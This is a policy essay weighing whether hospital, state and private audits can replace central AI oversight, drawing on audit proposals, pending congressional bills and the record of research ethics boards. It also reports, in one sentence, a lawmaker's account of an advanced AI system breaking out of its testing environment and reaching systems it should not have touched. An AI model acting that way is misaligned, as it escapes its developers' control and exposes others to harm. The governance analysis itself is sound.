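# Can decentralized institutional audits substitute for central AI oversight?

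## What central oversight does, and what it means to replace it

Many separate bodies check artificial intelligence in the United States. Hospitals test the software they buy, state agencies write and apply their own rules, and private firms audit AI products for the companies that make or use them. No national agency oversees all of it. Congress is considering bills on AI, including one that would require outside audits of companies developing advanced AI, but as of mid-September, none of the eleven that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

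In hospitals, several federal agencies share oversight of AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI devices before sale. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health software, including the systems that hold patient records. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services influence what hospitals adopt through payment and quality rules, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues deceptive claims. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) finds that none of these agencies coordinates the others or follows a tool from approval through its years of use, and it treats this as a defect. Whether it is one depends on whether the separate checks can together do what a single overseer would do.

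### Who checks

An audit is a structured check of a system or an organization against a stated standard, by someone who reports the result to others. The standard distinguishes an audit from a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the companies that train the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or company and "verification" for confirming a particular claim. An audit may involve both, but it ends in a judgement about whether the claim holds or the company meets the standard.

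Under central oversight, one body with authority over a whole country or sector sets standards, demands information, compares sites and enforces compliance. The review *Monitoring systems for public health program and policy implementation in community settings* describes decentralised systems as ones that spread ownership and data collection across agencies, often with local methods inside a shared framework. Because someone has to write that framework, a system that looks local can still have a centre.

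Local review is the checking that each institution or state does for its own cases, such as a hospital committee deciding whether to switch on a new alert. In many health systems, according to *From scanner to scalpel*, individual organizations make the key decisions about validation, safety and oversight of AI. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that local governance takes staff and money that many settings lack, but that it can deal with differences in a tool's performance between care settings, which is a good reason to keep some of these decisions local.

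A private audit is a check by an organization outside both the company and government. Papers label these auditors differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor whom the company hires "external" and keeps "third-party" for auditors it did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. *AI auditing* (2024) calls anyone with a contract with the audited company "internal". So an accounting firm that a social media company pays to examine its recommendation system is external in one paper and internal in the other. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a firm also counted as "independent" under the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act. It advises looking at the arrangement itself rather than the label. If the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences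 afterwards, the audit may work no differently from the company auditing itself.

### Five jobs

*The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, divides regulation into standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019). For AI, information gathering involves two tasks, because getting facts out of one company is different from combining facts from a thousand hospitals. Where private firms do the checking, somebody also has to check those firms. A central overseer therefore has five jobs: setting standards, compelling access to information, pooling results across sites, enforcing the standards, and overseeing the private firms that do the checking.

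Without a specific standard to audit against, auditors produce results that nobody can compare. Raji and colleagues surveyed thirteen audit schemes, from nursing homes to organic food, and found specific standards in nearly all of them. They cite a 2012 study by Eccles and colleagues, which found that under the same federal guidance some companies disclosed nothing about climate change, some used boilerplate and some gave emissions figures. A specific standard can still be too narrow. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), judges its scope too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. What a good standard for AI in general should contain is still in dispute, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports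 little agreement on what the key risks are. A hospital or a state can choose its own standard, but it cannot make others adopt the same one.

Compelling access means using a legal power to demand records, data or entry to a site. All the schemes in the Raji survey gave auditors some route to confidential information. Outsiders who study AI products often have none. New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist demand, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Buyers have some leverage. A large hospital chain can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor hands over its test results, though a small rural hospital probably can't.

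Pooling combines records from many sites so that patterns too faint to see at any one site become visible. The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System does this for medicines, collecting reports of harm and flagging products that draw repeated complaints. There is much less pooling of this kind for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that the organizations that build or deploy a system carry most of the duty to monitor it, each using its own operational data, and that public incident databases and market regulators can surface cases they miss. In the European Union, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), reports of serious incidents go to different parts of the system and nobody has a mandate to consolidate them. A pool also needs figures on use, since a product may draw many complaints only because many people use it.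 Complaint rates also differ between groups. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report street problems to city hotlines. Pooling does not strictly require a government, since a professional society could run a registry if enough hospitals sent it their data.

Enforcement covers fines, recalls and orders to take a product off the market. A hospital has less power, because it can switch a tool off only on its own wards. Publicity also prompts some withdrawals. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 AI failures from a public incident database and found a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of them, typically after the harm and under outside pressure. They coded the reports automatically, largely by keyword, so the figure is rough.

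Accounting offers an example of central oversight of auditors. After the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had also earned consulting fees from it, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Raji and colleagues cite a comparison in which auditors the board could inspect did better audits than auditors it could not, who typically audited foreign companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

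Local or private audits *substitute* for central oversight if results hold up without it, and *complement* it if they work only alongside it. Whether they can substitute has no single answer for oversight as a whole, because the same audit firm might gather evidence as well as a government inspector but be unable to ban a product. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, nearly all American, by who develops the audit, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who audits the auditor. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every step. For radio devices in telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Government tended to do more where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking was costly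 or involved sensitive information. The study does not measure how well any regime works.

### Delegation, withdrawal, and fields with no centre

People who favour scattered checking often point to precedents. These have quite different histories.

Under delegation, a central body keeps control of the standard and lets others apply it. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes this practice. Private checkers assess imported food, children's products, medical devices, mobile phones and much else against federal requirements, and the companies they inspect generally hire and pay them. The agency delegates technical tasks but keeps its authority. According to ACUS, the agency also keeps a duty of oversight, which it can meet by re-auditing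 a sample of the checkers' work, testing products off the shelf, and suspending or expelling checkers who break the rules. Delegation can still go too far. Brundage and colleagues count the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case of excessive self-certification, in which commercial pressure overrode safety.

Withdrawal is when the central body drops a standard and leaves others to decide whether to have one. ONC did this in October 2026 with a set of requirements for health software, a change that its *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents as a way to cut developers' costs. A hospital can still ask a vendor for whatever those requirements used to guarantee, but only as a customer.

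Delegation and withdrawal can look much the same from inside the hospital, with the same committee meeting to fill in the same form. But if the committee does the job badly or stops meeting, an agency that has delegated the work has the power to notice and act, whereas after a withdrawal nobody has that duty unless a state or an accrediting body takes it up.

Other fields were never run by a national body, and local institutions there grew up on their own and may have built substitutes for a centre over many decades. Insurance is the standard American example, where Congress handed regulation to the states by statute. The other two usual precedents, institutional review boards (IRBs) and credentialing, differ because they work under federal rules. IRBs are committees that review research on people before it starts, and credentialing is a hospital's check of a clinician's training and record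 before allowing that person to practise there. A good record for IRBs would therefore be evidence in favour of delegation, but only weak evidence about what happens when the federal rule is removed.

### One fault in two hundred hospitals

Suppose a company sells the same sepsis alert to 200 hospitals. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and the alert scores each patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results. The designers mistakenly made the software fill in a normal value when a blood test is missing. A patient whose doctor has not suspected an infection, and so has not ordered the test, gets a reassuring score. This is a *systemic model failure*, a fault in a model or its design that appears wherever the model is used.

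Suppose one of the 200 replaces its laboratory system. The new system reports lactate, which rises in sepsis, in milligrams per decilitre, but the alert is designed for millimoles per litre. The values are therefore about nine times too high, and they set off alarms throughout the building. This is a *site-specific failure*, one that occurs at only one site because of its patients, data or workflow.

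Staff at the hospital with the new laboratory system will probably find their fault within days, since the alarms are hard to ignore and the cause is on site. A national body watching averages across 200 hospitals might never notice it. The national body is better placed to notice the missing blood tests. If that fault causes three late sepsis diagnoses a year at each hospital, there will be 600 across the country, but nobody has a record of them all. Each hospital sees only its own three, which look like bad luck because doctors catch sepsis late for many reasons.

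A single hospital could still find the design fault by entering a made-up patient with no blood test into the software and checking the score. Local reviewers can therefore detect systemic failures, but they have to test for them, and the other 199 hospitals benefit only if the reviewers share what they find.

Real cases are harder to classify. Conteh and colleagues describe a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that scored above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in use across several hospitals (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss). Part of such a drop may come from the model and part from conditions at each hospital. Many companies also build products on the same general-purpose model, so a flaw in it can pass into all of them. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

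### Four questions for a documented harm

Cases can show how well decentralized checking works if we ask the same questions of each: who could have seen the fault, who did see it, how long that took, and whether the finding reached the other places at risk. The first question distinguishes reviewers who overlooked the evidence from those who never had enough of it. The last matters most for systemic failures, because a hospital that discovers the missing-value fault and switches off its alert without telling other hospitals protects only its own patients.

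Of the 480 failures that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, internal monitoring caught 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The 5% surely understates what internal checks catch, because a fault that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom gets into a public database, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. The 456 also combines regulators with journalists and other outside sources, so it doesn't show whether a central body would have done better.

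Raji and colleagues recount a case that took both an outside audit to reveal a problem and a central body to test for it across the industry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, regularly tested companies' face recognition software. With its access and pooled results, it was about as well placed as anyone to see that the software failed more often on some groups of people than on others, but for many years its standard did not cover this. The Gender Shades audit, by an outside group called the Algorithmic Justice League, found such differences first. NIST began to measure them only after that, and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

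## Three answers, and the points on which they part

The face recognition case gives a reason to want many independent checkers, because an outside group found the problem first, and a reason to want a central one, because NIST could then test software from across the industry.

People who write about AI oversight give three main answers. Some would leave most of the work to local and private audits. Some want a national overseer with legal powers. Others want private or local bodies to do the checking while a public body supervises them. Few writers hold any of these views in a pure form. They differ mostly over which of the five jobs can safely be decentralized.

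### Leaving most of the work to local and private audits

The same medical AI tool can do well in one hospital and badly in the next. Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022), in *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, attribute this to differences in patients, clinical practice and how people use health care, and to models that fit their training data too closely. A national regulator that approves software in isolation can't account for how a particular hospital's staff will use it. Models also need updating as the data change, and under the usual rules for medical devices a manufacturer has to reapply after each change. The FDA has proposed letting manufacturers set out their planned changes in advance, but this leaves the task to manufacturers, who don't see the tool in clinical use either.

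The FDA's workload is also growing. Panch and colleagues extended the 2014–2020 trend in AI devices by year of FDA decision in a straight line, projecting 185 submissions in 2025 and 274 in 2030. At constant efficiency, the agency would have needed about twice the resources by 2025 and would need nearly three times as much by 2030. They thought this an underestimate, because AI keeps getting cheaper to build. By late 2024 the FDA had approved more than 950 such devices, according to *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

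Panch and colleagues also think that clinical AI is more like a doctor's knowledge than a drug. The medical profession oversees doctors' knowledge through training, norms of practice and accountability for results, without FDA approval. Panch and colleagues would treat models the same way, with clinicians and hospitals answering for the tools they use.

Their proposal makes local regulation the default and keeps central regulation for tools that act with no clinician reviewing the output, tools with a high potential to harm patients, and tools that a country means to use nationally, such as in a screening program. They say this arrangement is "not currently feasible". Hospitals would first need a new medical specialty of clinical AI, with a separate committee to oversee it, much as an IRB oversees research. Courts or legislatures would have to settle who is liable when a doctor follows a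 model's bad advice. Researchers would need open data, including local data for testing each tool where it is used. Medical records would have to show which patients had received what Panch and colleagues call a "dose of AI", because at present it is often impossible to tell. Patients would also have to accept local checking as equivalent to national certification.

Several of these conditions have to be met centrally. A record of who has been exposed to which model is useful for tracking harm only if hospitals use the same codes, and somebody has to write those codes. Panch and colleagues also concede that their plan moves regulatory work to hospitals without reducing the total amount. They expect hospitals to do this work better if they have the funding.

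The argument also depends on who builds the models. Panch and colleagues expect hospitals to develop or adapt algorithms routinely with their own data. If they do, a mistake in one hospital's model may well affect only that hospital. But 200 hospitals that buy the same sepsis alert share its mistakes. It is unclear whether the proposal would put such an alert under central review, since doctors review its output and no government planned its use across the country. A regulator would have to decide that the harm from a missed case of sepsis is serious enough to require it. Panch and colleagues themselves describe an insurer's algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of illness. That harm came from a design choice, not from local conditions.

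Outside medicine, a prominent proposal of this kind is the regulatory market. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, published a first version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it at length in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures and agencies are bad at turning broad goals into technical requirements, and that governments usually deal with this by leaving the details to industry standards bodies. This creates what they call a democratic deficit, because private engineers end up making political choices. When a private institute wrote safety standards for riverboat steam boilers in 1836, this was acceptable because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair. The public can't easily get access to the standards, either. Hadfield and Clark paid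 about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must buy services from a licensed regulator, which can write requirements, monitor the company's data and collect fines. Companies can choose and switch regulators. Because every regulator must meet the same outcome to keep its licence, Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. The government measures the results, for instance by checking whether one regulator's clients have too many accidents, and can suspend or revoke licences. This differs from self-regulation, in which companies would also choose the goals.

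The scheme's attraction is that competing regulators can try different methods. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators check that face recognition works equally well for different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's output, and one puts cases before jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. Profits would also draw investment into checking, which gets very little now. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. And a government might find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, especially since each regulator would have a motive to report rivals who cheat.

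People who prefer many checkers also worry about relying on only one. An industry can win over its regulator, and Hadfield and Clark list some of the ways: campaign money, lobbying, shared professional networks and control of the information that the regulator relies on. A government can also reverse its policy. In October 2023 an executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the Secretary of Commerce the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The next administration rescinded the order in January 2025, and the federal duty ended for every developer at once. By contrast, when one hospital closes its AI committee, the other hospitals still have theirs. Having many checkers protects less well against industry influence than against a policy reversal, because a company that can pick its own checker has to win over only one.

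Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulatory market needs enough customers to support several regulators, and that it will struggle where only two or three companies make a kind of AI. That is close to the situation with the most capable models. The market also needs an outcome that somebody can count. Car accidents are frequent enough to compare from year to year, but nobody can compare rates of AI-assisted bioterrorism. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark instead propose that an expert group license red-teaming firms whose tests warrant "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists. They support the scheme mainly with analogies, such as the compliance software that banks bought after the 2008 financial crisis, rather than results from a working market.

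Other advocates of markets have since allowed a role for it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats it as one of several possible structures for pricing, measuring and reducing AI risk. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organization Fathom, argues that fixed rules will not work because the technology moves faster than any law. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world results. He said this in an endorsement of a federal bill, reproduced by Capitol Releases, so even his market is meant to operate under a national law.

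### A national overseer with legal powers

The case for a central overseer starts with the limited reason each institution has to prevent harm to others. A hospital has reason to test its software to protect its own patients, but little reason to pay for testing that would mostly benefit patients elsewhere. The same holds for any buyer of a product that contains a general-purpose model. If the fault is in the model, each buyer has to repeat the same test or go without it. Stein and colleagues argue more broadly that developers of advanced AI may severely harm people who never agreed to the risk, which is a standard economic reason for government to step in.

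Supporters of central oversight also doubt that companies will volunteer bad news. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of one of this year's bills, said in July that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it should not have touched. In a statement Trahan's office published, Houchin called this the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Auditors may keep quiet too. Stein and colleagues mention oil companies that kept their climate research to themselves and the auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal. They conclude that public bodies need a legal right to see what both companies and auditors know.

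The third worry is that if developers can pick their reviewers, the reviewers who ask for less will tend to get more work. Hadfield and Clark recognize this danger in their own scheme, so they make the licence depend on results. People who want a central overseer see no reason to create the problem.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Adam Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, argues that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and on foreign interference online, and that this failed both times. He wants the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies. The history is a good argument against letting companies check themselves, but a weaker one against private auditors in general, since social media companies mostly had no such auditors to answer to.

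Government agencies may also be better at technical detail than their critics allow. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that specifies how many test questions a developer must have and the required scores. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The state standards body wrote these rules soon after the regulation they implement. Their effect on the quality and cost of Chinese systems is unknown, and a precise rule can still measure the wrong thing, but the example counts against the claim that governments can't write technical rules quickly.

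*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the U.S. Congress as they stood on December 4. None is law, but all three would create a central regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the most control before release. Developers of advanced models would need a licence, and approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets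 no binding federal safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably in six months in how far it would replace state rules with federal ones. It grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports would have overridden for three years any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it scaled its requirements to the size of the developer and included independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans. The bill aimed in part to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but by then the sponsors had narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks that the bill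 covered, and left the states their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Trahan released a version that makes federal law a floor.

None of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws. The national overseer in these bills would therefore complement state regulation rather than replace it. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent audits, so it belongs partly with the proposals for supervised private checking.

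All three bills are about the most advanced models. A hospital's sepsis alert is usually much smaller software, and a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department would have no particular reason to look at it. Such a regulator might find a fault in a general-purpose model before hundreds of medical products depended on it, but would do little about a fault that the maker of one of those products had added.

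A central body can fail as well. Hadfield and Clark blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on the Federal Aviation Administration, whose oversight was badly underfunded. Government inspectors had reported this repeatedly before the crashes. Limited capacity also affects which places an agency inspects. In the thirteen audit schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, public inspectors seemed more likely to respond to complaints or signs of risk than to visit everyone.

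### Private or local checkers under public supervision

The third answer is to keep many auditors but put someone in charge of them. Its supporters accept that government lacks the staff to do all the auditing and that companies should not control the auditors. They disagree about which parts of the work a public body should do itself.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, some for profit and some not, examine the companies that train the most capable models. They would assess each company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware, information security and how its managers make decisions about safety. They would look at models used only internally as well as those the company sells. The auditors would see confidential material such as training records and staff interviews, under the kind of controls already used in financial audits. Findings would lapse when the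 facts behind them changed, since a conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days.

The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, which by their account means that no auditor could yet assure the public that a determined company was not deceiving it.

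Several safeguards are meant to keep the auditors honest. They would have to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between the industry and the audit firms. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors other than through the company under audit. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Some signatories of the proposal work at organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits.

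Part of Brundage and colleagues' plan is already under way. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline creates demand for auditors, but the plan also needs somebody to check whether the audits are any good.

Stein and colleagues give government a larger share. They use their nine regimes to derive a procedure for deciding who should do a given audit. A government should first judge how critical the audit is, using the features that went with heavier government involvement in those regimes. They would let the audited company choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardized. The government should then check who has, or could quickly build, the staff, skills and access. A large volume of routine audits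 favours private firms, which can expand faster than an agency.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues therefore divide the work by type of test. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would run the tests for critical risks that involve looking inside a model or handling dangerous information, such as how to get a model to help with a cyberattack. Private auditors under public supervision would cover a company's governance, most of its security, and standardized tests that only require querying the model. Even with this division, Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees, with up to a dozen auditors working on a single threat.

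Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor fits the type of risk, and they look for that fit because they did not measure results. Some of their measurements are indirect, such as using the number of Google News results to judge how much the public cares about an industry's risks. A longer version of the paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), explains that the main comparison leaves out one-off audits by independent civil society groups. The Gender Shades audit of face recognition was one such audit.

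*Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (Herman, Reece and Weissman, 2024) proposes supervised local checking in hospitals for AI that helps clinicians make decisions. The proposal is modeled on federal regulation of laboratory tests under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services administer. As Penn LDI describes the system, each laboratory has a director who is accountable for its work. Staff must verify that a test performs properly where they use it, keep monitoring it, document their procedures and submit to outside review. How much of this applies depends on the test. A pregnancy test is simple enough for people to use at home, while a test for cancer or a heart attack must meet the full set of requirements at every site.

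Applied to AI, this would give each hospital someone responsible for its models, much as Panch and colleagues want, but under a federal rule that the hospital can't opt out of. It would also cover software that the FDA generally does not. Many academic hospitals build their own AI systems, and most consider these exempt from FDA oversight because the hospitals don't sell them across state lines. Herman and colleagues would also make the companies that host clinical AI partly responsible, as CLIA already does with commercial laboratories.

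This model looks well suited to the sepsis alert that reads lactate in the wrong units, since a hospital that had to verify the alert after changing its laboratory system would probably catch the error. The alert that treats a missing blood test as normal is harder to catch, because staff at each of the 200 hospitals might check it against their own past patients, find that it performed as the manufacturer promised, and approve it. The outside review could catch this error by sending every hospital the same made-up patients, including one with no blood test, and comparing the scores with the right answers, but local staff would then be carrying out a central test.

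Herman and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know who would pay for the oversight, and they expect makers of electronic records to object that it is too burdensome. A group from Utah, Duke and Texas published a similar proposal about a week earlier. In *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, urges policymakers to build on existing laboratory frameworks instead of inventing new ones. Laboratory specialists would have a central role in such a system, and Herman directs a laboratory, so professional interest explains some of this support. But these specialists also know better than most people how local checking works under a federal rule.

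### Four points of dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions, on which the three positions make different predictions.

The most basic disagreement is over whether local reviewers judge competently and evenly. Panch and colleagues expect that people close to a tool, consulting patients from vulnerable groups among others, will notice problems that a national agency would miss. If they are right, hospitals will often reach different verdicts on the same tool because their patients and practices differ. Someone who wants a central overseer would expect the verdicts to vary with the reviewers' budgets and skills, so that two similar hospitals might well disagree. On Herman and colleagues' model, the unevenness should shrink where a federal rule names an accountable person and specifies what that person must check. Different verdicts alone can't settle the question,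 which requires comparing how reviewers in similar places judge the same case.

Early evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a study based on interviews, finds that monitoring of medical AI is generally underdeveloped, but that some staff have built inventive systems of their own. One clinical informaticist wanted a common standard, something like a car's service manual, with fixed intervals for checking the data and the model's performance.

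The three answers also differ on whether separate audits can detect a fault that all sites share. Supporters of local and private audits expect that with enough reviewers using enough different methods, one of them will find it. That depends on the methods being different. If every auditor uses the same test data from the vendor, they all have a *shared blind spot*, a flaw that each of them misses for the same reason, and adding auditors doesn't help. An auditor who does find the fault also has to tell the other sites. Supporters of a central overseer expect that most shared faults will stay hidden until someone combines the records, because each site has too few cases to reveal them. Brundage and colleagues would audit the company that makes the model, so that nobody has to infer the fault from scattered patients. They think a good audit of the developer should find faults that its customers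 don't.

The three answers also differ on whether auditors will tell the truth about the companies that choose them. Hadfield and Clark predict that they will, as long as a government measures results and is prepared to take licences away. They argue that neither condition held for the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which were protected from liability for bad ratings and had no formal government oversight. People who want a central overseer expect auditors to become lenient again even with a licence at stake, because losing a client is a more immediate threat than the remote possibility of losing a licence. Brundage and colleagues think the outcome depends on how auditors are selected and paid, which makes their position the easiest to adjust and the hardest to refute. Evidence about auditors' pay in other industries is directly relevant here. Only a minority of the schemes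 that Raji and colleagues studied protected auditors' independence by making them rotate between the companies they audit.

The last dispute is about whether auditors without legal power get enough access. Hadfield and Clark argue that auditors in a regulatory market would not need legal power, because every company must have a regulator and a regulator can make access a condition of its services. That holds only if regulators don't compete for clients by asking for less access. Outside such markets, supporters of local audits rely on contracts and the buyer's right to walk away. Supporters of a central overseer predict that companies will grant access when it suits them and restrict it when an audit is about to find something embarrassing.

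Brundage and colleagues think private access can work, since companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and penetration testers. But they find that AI developers now grant such access through individual contracts, on terms outsiders rarely see, and can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes. Stein and colleagues oppose relying on such private arrangements for the most sensitive tests, and would have governments require security clearances for people who see inside the most capable models. To judge between these positions in a given case, it helps to know what the auditor asked for, what the company refused, and whether the auditor was free to disclose the refusal.

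## Research ethics boards: local review under a federal rule

Herman and colleagues want hospitals to check their own AI under a mandatory federal rule. Oversight of research on people has worked roughly this way for fifty years. Institutional review boards (IRBs) judge studies, while federal agencies write the standard and can inspect the boards. The boards' record shows how consistently local reviewers apply a federal rule and how closely the agencies monitor them.

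### What a board decides

The U.S. system of research ethics boards grew out of a scandal over a study that the Public Health Service began in 1932. The study followed hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis, to record how the disease develops. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it until an Associated Press article exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health money for research on people to set up a board to review that research. This history comes from *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress.

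In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, known as the Common Rule, for the research they conduct or support. The FDA has similar rules for trials of the drugs, devices and other products it regulates, whoever funds the trials. Privately funded research that involves no such product can fall outside both sets of rules.

A researcher covered by these rules must send the board a study plan and the volunteers' consent form. The board has at least five members from different backgrounds, and none may review a study in which they have a conflict of interest. The board checks that the study keeps risks as low as possible, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, that the researchers choose their subjects fairly, and that the form explains the risks in language people can understand. If the risk is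 more than minimal, a majority of the board must meet to review the study, including at least one nonscientist. The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it, and it must review riskier studies again at least once a year.

Research ethics boards have more power than most AI auditors. A study can't start until the board approves it, and the board doesn't rely on voluntary cooperation to see the protocol.

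Two federal bodies oversee the boards. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), a small office within HHS, covers research that HHS conducts or supports, and the FDA covers trials of the products it regulates. Boards register with OHRP, and institutions that want federal money file an "assurance", a written promise to follow the Common Rule. Both agencies inspect some boards routinely and others after a complaint, and their penalties can be severe. From 1998 to 2002, HHS halted or limited federally funded studies at eight leading institutions, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns for faster review.

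IFP argues that this crackdown made the boards worse. Inspectors had focused on whether boards documented each step, so universities hired compliance staff and their boards began to put paperwork ahead of ethical judgment. IFP is advocating a policy, but it relies here on the sociologist Sarah Babb, who reached much the same conclusion in a book on the boards. A central agency that can check only records is likely to get good records, but not necessarily good ethical judgment.

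### Different verdicts on the same study

Boards that apply the same federal rule often disagree. IFP cites a review of 52 studies of IRBs that found wide variation in review times and decisions, even on identical protocols. One such study, *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006), followed a low-risk project at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics. The researchers had designed the project to qualify for expedited review, in which a single experienced member can decide. Ten sites handled it that way, 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it from review and one rejected it as too risky. The clinics belonged to one health system and the researchers proposed the same work at each, so differences between patients can't explain much of the variation.

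Disagreement alone doesn't show which board was right. The GAO avoided this problem in 2008 and 2009 by inventing a study that no board should have approved. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress that investigators had made up a company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards, which belong to no research institution and charge for their reviews.

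GAO investigators submitted a proposed study of a medical device to three ethics boards. One board approved it unanimously, after asking for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and no board member checked the FDA's public database. The other two boards asked for much more information, such as the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the investigators gave up. A member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Someone at one of these boards asked the GAO whether any other board had approved the study. A board that turns down a dangerous study has no routine way of warning the next board that receives it.

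Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the GAO chose them partly because they asked for less paperwork at the start. But none of the three questioned the fictitious researcher's forged license or invented résumé, not even the careful boards that judged the science better.

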